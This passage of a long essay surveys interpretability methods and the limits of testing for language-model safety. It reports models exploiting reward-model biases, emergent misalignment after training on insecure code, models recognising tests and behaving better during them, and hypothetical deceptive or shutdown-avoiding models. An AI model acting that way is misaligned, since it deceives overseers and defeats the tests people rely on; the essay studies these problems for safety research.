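The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, found using a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for the intermediate step, since nothing in the Dallas prompt mentions California and a memorised link from Dallas to Austin could not have produced that answer.

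Other graphs revealed steps that are not visible in the output. Asked for a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the model activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before it started the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They found planned words like these in about half the poems they examined.

Haiku also adds numbers differently from the small clock networks. For 36 + 59, some features estimate the rough size of the sum, while others detect that one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 and make answers ending in 5 more likely. Almost no single feature represents the full answer before the last layers.

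### What share of the model do the graphs cover?

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the prompts and judged the results themselves. They published the successes and say that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

Ameisen and colleagues made more formal measurements. They ran the replacement model for a small 18-layer language model without the error terms, and its most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of cases. They counted only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so easy cases did not inflate the figure. For Haiku, 30 million features still left a normalised error of 21.7% in reproducing the neurons' output.

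The researchers also measured how much of a graph comes from features and how much from error terms. In one example from the 18-layer model, error terms supplied 20% of the input to the parts that mattered most. Only 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the words in the prompt, because the gaps accumulate from step to step. If features account for 80% of the input at each step, they account for only 64% over two steps. Simplifying a graph enough to read it typically removes another fifth of the behaviour it explains.

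These percentages leave out attention. A graph shows what information moved from one word to another but not why the model moved it. For instance, the 18-layer model correctly completed the acronym of the invented "National Digital Analytics Group" after seeing its first letter, yet the word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affected where the model directed its attention.

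A graph can also reach the right answer through steps that the model doesn't use. When the researchers made the same change to the original model and to the version behind the graph, the effects were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew with each further layer. One cause is that their features can write to every later layer at once. On a prompt about capitals, an alternative method showed a seven-step chain made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which their own method collapsed into the first layer. Collapsing the chain makes the graph easier to read, but hides any back-and-forth between Copenhagen and Denmark features that the original model may rely on.

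No single figure measures how much of a language model researchers understand. The 50% measures how often a substitute gives the same output, and the quarter measures how often experts felt they had learned something. Neither is a share of everything the model does for its users.

### Features from random networks

An untrained network is also a useful comparison for features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia family of language models and on copies with random weights. A language model labelled each feature, then used the label to judge which of the marked words activated the feature. In many settings, particularly with the larger models, the scores were about as good for random networks as for trained ones.

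The scores for feature labels fell almost to chance when Heap and colleagues gave every word a new random code each time it appeared. This suggests that many labels describe regularities in the text. Even a random network responds to "Paris" in a similar way each time it occurs, so an autoencoder can find a "Paris" feature that is easy to label. But in the trained networks, features in deeper layers responded to a wider variety of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while in the random ones they mostly responded to one word or a few. The autoencoders were evidently picking up something the trained models had learned that the usual scores didn't measure.

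Korznikov and colleagues tested autoencoders on artificial activations made from 3,200 known directions, about 20 of them active at a time. In the simplest version of the test, one popular type of autoencoder accounted for about two thirds of the variation but found only three of the directions. Another type found 99.9% of them. When some directions were active much more often than others, as happens with features in real text, the second type found 43% and the other three types found 7–9%, mostly those active most often.

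Researchers compared ordinary autoencoders with partly random ones on real language models, where nobody knows the true features. In the partly random versions, they fixed some parts at random values or kept them close to those values. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the ordinary ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing specific facts in the model. The editing result is more worrying, because it means a successful intervention doesn't show that researchers have found the units the model itself uses.

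The comparison slightly favours the random versions, though. In the version that copied activations best, each direction could move up to about 37° from its random starting point. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions are nearly always within a few degrees of a right angle, so a turn of 37° towards a real feature allows a lot of learning.

Sparse autoencoders also gave disappointing results in steering, where researchers add a feature's direction to a model's activations and see whether the output changes as the feature's label suggests. *AxBench* (2025) compared ways of making a model bring a given concept into its answers. Simple baselines did better than sparse autoencoders, and asking for the concept in the prompt worked best. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replied that the test had underrated autoencoders. When they used labelled examples to choose and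 name the features, steering came close to the performance of LoRA, a form of further training that takes relatively little compute. The autoencoders had found useful directions, but the original labels hadn't reliably identified them. Needing labelled examples makes an autoencoder less attractive, since its main appeal was that it could find concepts nobody had thought to look for. Doing worse than prompting is weaker evidence against it, because a prompt can control a model without explaining anything about how it works.

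### Were the neurons readable all along?

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was largely a mistake. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find some of the best-known early evidence for superposition, including a circuit in an image network where a car feature seemed to be hidden among neurons for dogs. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, so nothing was hidden there.

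In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models, and also argues that many jobs that look unrelated grew out of each other during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone could count that as one job or three. Cammarata accepts that the 90% estimate depends on such choices and calls the whole argument a working hypothesis.

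*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports several tests of neuron descriptions that don't depend on how one counts a neuron's jobs. Given only a description, a language model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a passage, but this was fairly easy because the alternatives were random passages. A harder test was to switch a neuron off and replace its activity with activity simulated from its description. For strong activations, this undid 73% of the repairable damage caused by switching the neuron off. AI agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

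Anthropic researchers reached a similar conclusion by looking at how neurons affect the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in a Llama model that responds both to text about a password-cracking tool and to text about the fourth Gospel. The tool is called John the Ripper, and the neuron makes the word "John" more likely in both cases. Shone and Dunlap read these effects with the J-lens, which *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) describes as a way to read out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This test is more lenient than Cammarata's, because a neuron can pass it while contributing unrelated concepts at different times. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually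 requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent something related to the fact.

Researchers disagree about how far neurons can replace learned features. Ameisen and colleagues found neurons substantially worse than their own features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) later found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that neurons give as sparse a description as autoencoders do, and used neurons to trace circuits. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a position in between, expecting superposition in the running list of activations that the layers share but not in the neurons.

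The most serious difficulty may be the number of neurons. Tigges and colleagues tested a model that sends each token through a few of many small networks, called experts. They could switch off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the chosen experts with a 2.9% rise in loss. inneratom-ai (2026) points out in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that this figure excludes one expert that is always on. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons. inneratom-ai also applied the same 2.9% limit on the rise in loss to 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

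Even perfect descriptions of all these neurons would not explain how they work together, and Jonas and Kording ran into the same problem with the transistors of the Donkey Kong chip. The descriptions may also fail on unfamiliar text. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) notes that one original aim of this research was to predict how models behave in new situations, so it matters which prompts researchers use to test an explanation.

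### Searching for a hidden objective

Incomplete understanding might still be enough to catch a serious problem. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested this with an auditing game. They taught a language model about a list of biases in reward models, which are programs that score a model's answers during training. One example was a supposed preference for chocolate in recipes. They then trained the model to exploit some of these biases, and it also exploited others on the list that its training had never rewarded.

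Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and did not find it. This doesn't show how much examining the model's internals contributed, because the successful teams used sparse autoencoders but also searched the training data and tried prompts meant to expose the objective. Since only one team worked without the weights and data, chance or skill could also have mattered.

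Lindsey and colleagues examined a model with this kind of training and found features for reward-model biases that were active in every conversation, even when the biases were irrelevant. After a list of law schools, the model urged the user to call the emergency number in 42% of samples and to vote in 56%. Suppressing the bias features reduced these figures to 6% and 0%. But the researchers already knew what the model had learned to do. They warn that if the problem were unknown, there is a very significant likelihood that their method would miss the computation that matters.

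Neurons may help with such searches too. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron in a model before and after further training, which helped an auditor find behaviours the training had planted. Using neurons to steer models also worked about as well as using trained methods, but neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

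Some leading teams have lowered their ambitions. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced in December 2025 that Google DeepMind's team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, towards problems in current models. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much more than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only its text may miss more of what it is doing.

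## Can prediction alone support a claim that an AI system is safe in new conditions?

Researchers can explain only a small part of what a large language model does, so a company that wants to release one relies mainly on tests. Testers send the model thousands of requests, count how often it does something harmful, and use the count to predict how it will behave in public use. The prediction depends on assumptions about the tests, and those assumptions are most likely to fail in new conditions.

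### What 10,000 clean tests show

Suppose a model has the same probability p of causing harm each time someone uses it. The chance that it passes n tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A large p would make a clean record very unlikely, so a tester can reject every value of p for which that chance is below 5%. The largest value she can't reject satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so

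p ≈ 3/n

The rule of three gives an upper limit on the risk of an event that hasn't been observed. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug-safety specialists use it for side effects that nobody in a trial had. If none of 1,500 patients had a stroke, the risk could still be as high as 1 in 500, though it may be much lower.

If a language model passes 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is 3 in 10,000 uses. If people use the model a billion times a day, that limit allows up to 300,000 failures a day. To lower the limit to one failure a day, testers would need 3 billion tests without a failure.

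Even these figures assume that the tests are independent. If testers write 100 questions and reword each one 100 times, they have 10,000 tests but perhaps little more information than 100 would give, and the limit for 100 tests is 3%. The figures also assume that the model stays the same. If the company trains it further, even to correct a fault that the tests exposed, the results describe only the earlier version.

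The most doubtful assumption is that the tests are a fair sample of real use. Suppose that 1% of uses are of a kind the testers never tried. The tests give no information about the failure rate there, so without other evidence it could be anything up to 100%. The limit for all uses together becomes

0.99 × 0.0003 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.0103

or about 1%, which is 10 million failures a day. Ten times as many tests of the same kind would lower it only from 1.03% to 1.003%. Nobody expects a model to fail at every unfamiliar request, but the reason for expecting it to do better has to come from somewhere other than the number of tests. Good results on familiar cases are not enough, as the image networks of D'Amour and colleagues showed.

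### Testing for very high reliability

Aviation engineers ran into the limits of testing long before language models existed. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a common requirement that critical equipment on airliners fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in any given critical system, and each aircraft has many of these systems.

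Nobody can confirm an extremely low failure rate by testing. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Engineers who tested a single copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait 114 years, and one failure would still be too little data for a good estimate.

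Engineers can extrapolate a program's reliability from the faults they fix, but each remaining fault causes failures more rarely than the last and so takes longer to find. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli examined, a program failed on 98% of its inputs after the first correction and on fewer than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would be reliable enough for an airliner after 23 corrections, but engineers would need about 340,000 years to find the twenty-third fault. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

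Testers of language models can run many copies at once and don't have to wait for a flight to end, which gives them an advantage. In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) acknowledge that faster computers have made very large simulated tests feasible, and they say that no fixed number marks the limit of what tests can show. They add that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the simulation is accurate and whether the program that marks the results is right. With language models, another model often does the marking. If that model would miss a subtle but dangerous answer, even a billion tests won't help much in finding it.

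Littlewood and Strigini also explain why testing software gives less evidence about new conditions than testing a bridge does. If a bridge holds 100 tonnes, an engineer can be confident that it will hold 50, because she understands how load affects it. She can therefore test it under more stress than it will meet in use. Software usually fails because of a particular combination of inputs, not because some quantity, such as load, is too large. Engineers don't have a general measure of how stressful an environment is for a program, so they can't use its reliability in one environment to calculate its reliability in another.

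### The case for trusting results without explanations

Doctors can treat patients successfully using predictions they can't explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Limiting doctors to treatments they understood would have harmed many patients.

Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons used to remove as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer because they believed this would make the cancer less likely to return. Trials eventually showed that the theory was wrong. Researchers also expected large doses of vitamins to prevent disease. They stopped one trial of people at high risk of lung cancer early because participants who received beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A got more cancer and died more often. Machine learning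 has had similar trouble with convincing theories, such as the original explanation of why batch normalisation works.

The comparison with drug trials supports careful testing, but a drug's approval covers a stated illness and dose. Patients outside the trial may be older or sicker than those in it, but they still have much the same biology. A company could similarly restrict a network that reads retinal photographs to the kinds of cameras and patients on which it has been accurate. A chatbot that people use for almost anything is harder to restrict. Some users will also look for requests that make it fail, which has no equivalent in a drug trial.

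### Forecasting failures before they happen

Testers can learn more from each test if they measure how close the model came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues do this with elicitation probabilities in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). A model may comply with a request for dangerous instructions only once in 10 million attempts. The researchers can find this out without making that many attempts, by choosing a harmful answer and multiplying together the probabilities the model gives to each token in it.

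Most requests have a tiny elicitation probability, and much of the risk comes from the few with the highest. Jones and colleagues found that these highest values often rise in a regular way as the number of requests grows:

−log p(n) = K / nᵇ

Here p(n) is the elicitation probability that one request in n reaches or exceeds, and K and b are constants fitted to the ten highest values in the test. Suppose that p is 1 in 100 million for the worst request in a hundred and 1 in 10,000 for the worst in a thousand. The number of zeros has halved from eight to four. If it keeps halving with every tenfold increase in n, p will be 1 in 100 for the worst of 10,000 requests and 1 in 10 for the worst of 100,000. A tester who had seen only refusals in 1,000 requests could then predict that the model would fail to refuse some requests once it received many more.

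The formula comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample. The theory uses general properties of samples to explain why the curve should have this shape, but it doesn't explain how the model works.

In the main tests, the researchers had a model write requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000 requests, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. If they had recorded only whether the model passed or failed on each of the 900 requests, a result with no failures would have shown only that the failure rate was probably below 1 in 300. Across all test sizes, some as small as 100 requests, the forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. They were too low in about a third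 of cases, while forecasts from a simpler statistical method were too low in 72%.

The method also worked on a different kind of problem. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 sets of instructions that gave a model various jobs and personalities. From a small sample, they forecast how likely the model would be, under the worst instructions, to choose options such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. The average error was 5 percentage points. But the model was only answering multiple-choice questions, and its answers may be a poor guide to what it would do with real tools.

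These results extend what a test shows to many more requests of the same kind. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the kind of request changes, and they note that attackers may adapt to the model and people may use it in new ways. Their method reduces the problem of having too few tests but does not address the untested 1%.

### Training on bad code

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code. The model then also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

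In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found that training on bad advice in any of eight fields could also cause it. After training on incorrect advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Good test results from before this training would no longer have applied. Testing the retrained model only on questions about cars would have revealed the bad car advice but missed the harmful answers on other subjects.

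Ordinary tests could detect the problem once someone thought to ask the right questions, and Wang and colleagues measured it with only 44 prompts. But testers can also miss a change if they count only the overall rate of misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that a low overall rate can hide large changes in particular behaviours.

To find the cause, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features and looked for those that became more active after the training. The most important one, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, was normally active on text such as quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o had learned from its original training text to imitate many kinds of character, including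 bad ones who give bad advice. Training on bad advice would then strengthen its tendency to write as one of these bad characters, with their other habits as well.

This explanation helped the researchers detect a problem that their test had missed. They trained models on different mixtures of good and bad examples. When 5% of the health advice examples were bad, the model's misalignment score was still zero, but the toxic persona feature was already noticeably more active. The score had risen by the time 25% were bad. The feature was also more active in a model trained to cheat on programming tasks, which scored zero on the same test but was more deceptive on other tests.

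Wang and colleagues are careful not to overstate what this proves. They knew what behaviour they were looking for, had questions that reliably produced it, and compared the model before and after brief training. The teams in the auditing game did not know in advance what was wrong with their model.

### Does an explanation carry over to new conditions?

Later research has made emergent misalignment look less mysterious and less uniform. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both very large, and found that stopping training early usually prevented it. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes the effect as brittle. A few good examples seemed to remove it almost at once, largely because the good and bad answers differed in length.

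*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) showed that researchers can partly predict where the bad behaviour will appear. Before the harmful training, the researchers recorded a model's internal activations for 822 test prompts and measured how far each lay from the average of the training examples. After the training, prompts closer to that average generally drew more evil answers. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73, against −0.07 in the same models before the training. These figures are for groups of similar prompts and the best-fitting layer of each network, so the prediction for any single prompt would be less accurate. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also reports that activations recorded before training could predict a model's behaviour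 afterwards.

This distance is something like the measure of stress that Littlewood and Strigini said software lacked. It lets a tester estimate how far a harmful effect will spread from the cases that caused it. But it was developed for one effect, which someone had to discover before anyone could fit a curve to it.

Li and colleagues also tested whether an earlier explanation of misalignment holds in new conditions. Previous research had found that models trained on different kinds of bad advice shared a "misalignment direction" in their activations, and that removing it made them behave better. In an open model called Olmo, Li and colleagues found nearly the same direction after training on bad medical advice as after training on bad financial advice (a similarity of 0.77, where 1 is identical). But the direction after training on insecure code was unrelated to the medical one (−0.04).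 The earlier explanation implies that removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice should make it behave better, but when Li and colleagues tried this, the model became more misaligned.

This doesn't refute Wang and colleagues, who used a different method on a different model and found that their feature worked for both code and advice. Some of the mechanism may also be shared, since *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that three of the five most important attention heads were the same in every version of the model it examined. But an explanation that researchers have checked in some cases can fail when they extend it to others, just as a trend can.

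An explanation still has the advantage over a trend of suggesting where else to look. If misalignment comes from imitating bad characters, insecure code should be only one of many causes, and anything else such characters typically write might have the same effect. The results with bad advice in eight fields, including car maintenance, supported this. A record of failures on insecure code would not have suggested testing those fields.

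### When a model recognises the test

Language models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested and act differently. This undermines the rule of three, and more tests can't fix the problem, because a clean record then shows only how the model behaves during tests. Similarly, the US government found in 2015 that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that detected laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

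Researchers had first noticed the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road. They didn't need to understand the software, only to test the cars in conditions that it did not recognise as a test. Testers of language models can similarly use real requests from the public when a failure would do no damage, but they have to simulate the most dangerous situations. An explanation of how a model recognises a simulation would be valuable there, since researchers could interfere with the recognition and see whether the model's behaviour changed.

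### Combining the evidence in a safety case

Engineers in some industries have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. In a report on software, the National Academies similarly recommended that developers state exactly which critical properties they claim for a system and what they assume about its environment. Stating claims this way makes it easier to see which parts rest on tests and which rest on something else.

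In 2024 Arthur Goemans and colleagues published a template of this kind for the risk that a language model will help people carry out cyberattacks. The developer first describes how an attack could cause serious harm, then works out what an attacker would need the model to do. The developer then tests the model on similar but more manageable tasks and, if the model fails them, argues that it could not help much with a real attack.

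The test results are evidence from prediction. The account of how attacks work explains why those results matter, but it doesn't explain the network. This type of argument holds up fairly well in new conditions, because a model that can't do something won't do it in any setting. However, the testers must be sure they have seen the best the model can do, since a change of wording can hide an ability, as it did with o3-mini and ciphers. The argument also stops working once a model can do the tasks. The developer must then show that the model won't cause harm even though it could, which is much harder.

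Tests and explanations can support each other for claims of that kind, but how much depends on how rare the failure is. Suppose evidence from inside a network makes a researcher 90% sure that it has no harmful tendency of a certain type. If the tendency existed and appeared in one use in a thousand, the network would have only a 0.005% chance of passing 10,000 tests, so a clean record would make her almost certain that the tendency is absent. But if the tendency appeared in one use in a million, the network would have a 99% chance of passing all the tests, so a clean record would raise her confidence only to 90.1%. At a billion uses a day, such a tendency would cause 1,000 failures daily.

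For very rare failures, nearly all the confidence has to come from evidence other than the tests. Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion about aircraft software. They add that careful design and mathematical proof are evidence that a program has no faults, but not that it fails at a particular low rate. A proof also applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be inaccurate.

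Even a small doubt about such evidence can account for most of the estimated risk of failure. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues argue in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011) that people can rarely be certain of a safety claim and should treat their confidence in it formally. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a system fails less than once in 100,000 uses. If she knows nothing about how often it fails if she is wrong, she has to allow that it might fail every time, so the overall probability of failure could be as high as about 1%. A safety case based on interpretability would need to leave much less doubt than that, and attribution graphs cannot yet do so.

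### Which claims can each kind of evidence support?

Tests alone can support the claim that a particular version of a model rarely causes harm in the kinds of use the tests represent. Forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues can extend that claim to perhaps a hundred times as many uses, though their errors are sometimes large. A company can also make new conditions familiar by releasing a model to a few people, watching what happens, and then giving more people access. This is a sensible way to handle mistakes that people can notice and correct, but it does not help with harms so serious that even one instance would be unacceptable.

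A developer who claims that a model is safe in untested conditions needs a reason to think those conditions resemble the tested ones in the ways that affect safety. Engineers have such a reason for a bridge because they understand how it carries weight. For the network that learned clock arithmetic, the reason could be the rotation method. Researchers understand only parts of how large language models work. That partial understanding may justify a narrow claim, such as that a certain kind of training data won't trigger a known problem, but it doesn't justify a general claim that a model will be safe wherever people use it.

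According to Littlewood and Strigini, people who need a system to be more reliable than anyone can demonstrate have three choices. They can use it with limited confidence, decide not to use it, or set a less demanding requirement, at least at first. Littlewood and Strigini considered setting a less demanding requirement a social and political decision about acceptable risk, and said nobody should present it as a technical finding.

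## Should research aim at better prediction or better understanding?

Littlewood and Strigini's three choices take the available evidence as given. Researchers can also try to improve that evidence, either with more accurate models and tests or with better explanations of how models work. Their time and money are limited, and they disagree about which approach deserves more.

### The case for putting performance first

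*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues from 70 years of AI research that methods which exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of a problem. The program that defeated the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to build in human understanding of chess. Much the same happened in Go 20 years later. In the recurring pattern Sutton describes, building in knowledge helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from search or learning on a larger scale. He concludes that minds are too complex for simple theories, and that researchers should build systems that can make discoveries for themselves.

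This is good evidence about how to build a capable system, but weaker evidence about whether to study the system afterwards, because in Sutton's examples the only goal was a high score. A chess program that wins has done what its designers wanted, even if they can't explain its moves.

Donoho (2023), a statistician at Stanford, also favours measured performance in *Data Science at the Singularity*, but attacks Sutton's essay. He credits the field's rapid progress to researchers sharing their data, sharing code that anyone can rerun, and competing on public problems with a numerical score. He thinks scale alone is an inefficient way to make progress. If a model's error is proportional to the amount of data raised to the power −0.1, halving the error takes 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as much data. A good idea can bring a larger gain. The fast Fourier transform, one of his examples, cut the number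 of steps needed to analyse n measurements from about n² to about n log n, which is roughly 50,000 times fewer steps for a million measurements.

Donoho predicted that brute scaling would probably not work as well in the next decade as it had in the last. The loss of OpenAI's models fell faster in 2026 than before, which doesn't fit that forecast well, though better methods may explain the faster drop as much as scale does.

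He acknowledges that papers produced this way report only what a particular program did on a particular dataset by a particular measure. Such claims are easy to check, but they leave out counterfactuals about what would happen under other conditions. He observes that traditional science was full of these and that younger researchers have little patience for them. By Woodward's standard, though, an explanation consists of such counterfactuals, so a field that stops discussing them can improve its scores quickly and still not know what will happen when conditions change.

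### The case for urgency

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, argued for understanding in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025. A deceptive model would try to behave well, so its behaviour is unreliable evidence of whether it is deceptive. Amodei compares relying on behaviour to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. He hopes for an "MRI for AI", a check-up that would be likely to reveal whether a model tends to lie or seek power.

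He wants developers to treat such a scan much as they treat held-out data. If they train a model until its scan looks clean, the model may learn to produce clean scans while still having the fault. Even using the scan repeatedly to adjust training would gradually make it less reliable as an independent check.

An imperfect scan would still help if it caught some faults that ordinary tests miss. Suppose that the tests catch 90% of serious faults and a scan catches 30%, including 30% of those the tests miss. Using both would reduce the share of missed faults from 10% to 7%. The scan would add nothing if it found only faults that the tests also find.

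The weak point of the plan is its timing. Amodei bet on a reliable scan within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035, but he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. He suggested export controls on chips to gain a year or two, but by his own estimates that might not be enough. Anthropic also aimed to use interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. By late 2026, its interpretability team had shifted its priorities towards narrower problems in current models.

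### Is full understanding the wrong goal?

A month after Amodei's essay, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott replied in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They regard a large network as a complex system like the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by following every molecule. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, and Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could compress its behaviour by a factor of a billion, to a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. A short summary would also leave out the odd cases that no simple rule covers, which are often the dangerous ones.

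Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the poor track record of attempts to explain how neural networks work. Saliency maps, for example, are supposed to highlight the parts of an image that matter to a network's decision, but researchers found that the maps barely changed when they set some of the network's layers to random values. DeepMind researchers spent months identifying the parts of a large language model involved in one task, and those parts did less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study patterns of activity across many neurons and use them to control models directly, for instance to make them more honest.

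The argument from size is a good one against explaining a whole model in a paragraph, but few people need to do that. A single behaviour can have a short explanation, as the Dallas example suggests. The point about odd cases also applies to their own approach, since a pattern across many neurons is a summary. Their strongest evidence is the track record, but they overstate it by calling the returns "roughly nonexistent". They don't discuss attribution graphs, which Anthropic had published earlier that year.

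In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people usually want it as a means to another goal, such as avoiding discrimination. They may be able to reach that goal without it. A bank could check a lending program for discrimination by comparing its decisions on similar applicants from different groups, without knowing how the program works.

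Krishnan's advice is sound when people know which faults they are worried about. The researchers on the pneumonia project were worried about faults that nobody had thought of yet, so they could not test for them directly.

### Understanding for a purpose

Neel Nanda, who analysed the network that learned clock arithmetic, has become less hopeful about explaining large models in the same detail. In a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, he said he thought the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, he and his colleagues at Google DeepMind propose pursuing understanding as far as it helps with a measurable task that matters for safety.

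The main example from Nanda's team is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0% because it had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations for this recognition. When they subtracted that direction, the rate rose to about 8%. The researchers understood very little about how the model recognised a test, and features from sparse autoencoders had worked no better. Nanda's team acknowledges that changing a model's activations in experiments like this can have side effects. Some of the 8% might therefore come from side effects and not from the loss of test awareness.

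The team came to this approach partly through its own mistakes. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged them largely by how closely they copied a network's activations, without knowing what a smaller error would make possible. It learned more by trying to use the autoencoders. For instance, the researchers had predicted that classifiers built from readable features would work better on unfamiliar data, but mostly they didn't.

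A measurable task can mislead too. A lie detector could score well by catching models that openly write that they are about to lie, yet miss a model that deceives strategically. The team therefore recommends checking regularly whether a task still represents the real goal. It considers ambitious reverse-engineering one bet among several and doesn't want it to stop.

### What the disagreement depends on

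Amodei and Nanda agree that partial understanding is useful, and even Hendrycks and Hiscott's method relies on knowing what some patterns of activity represent. They disagree more about how soon a fuller understanding could arrive. Someone who expects it within a decade has a reason to invest in it now, while someone who thinks it can't be reached should spend the money on better tests and direct control. Nanda's team particularly values work that produces useful results within two to five years, because very powerful systems may exist by then.

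All of them are concerned with more serious errors than Sutton and Donoho are. In a public competition, a bad method leads to one failed entry, and competitors learn from it. That is an excellent way to make progress when failures are visible and do little damage, but it doesn't protect against a first failure that does lasting harm. For most safety work on current models, Nanda's approach seems the most sensible, because researchers find out fairly quickly whether their understanding is useful. Some people should still pursue fuller explanations, since researchers who study only the faults they can measure are likely to miss others.

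### When AI systems do the research

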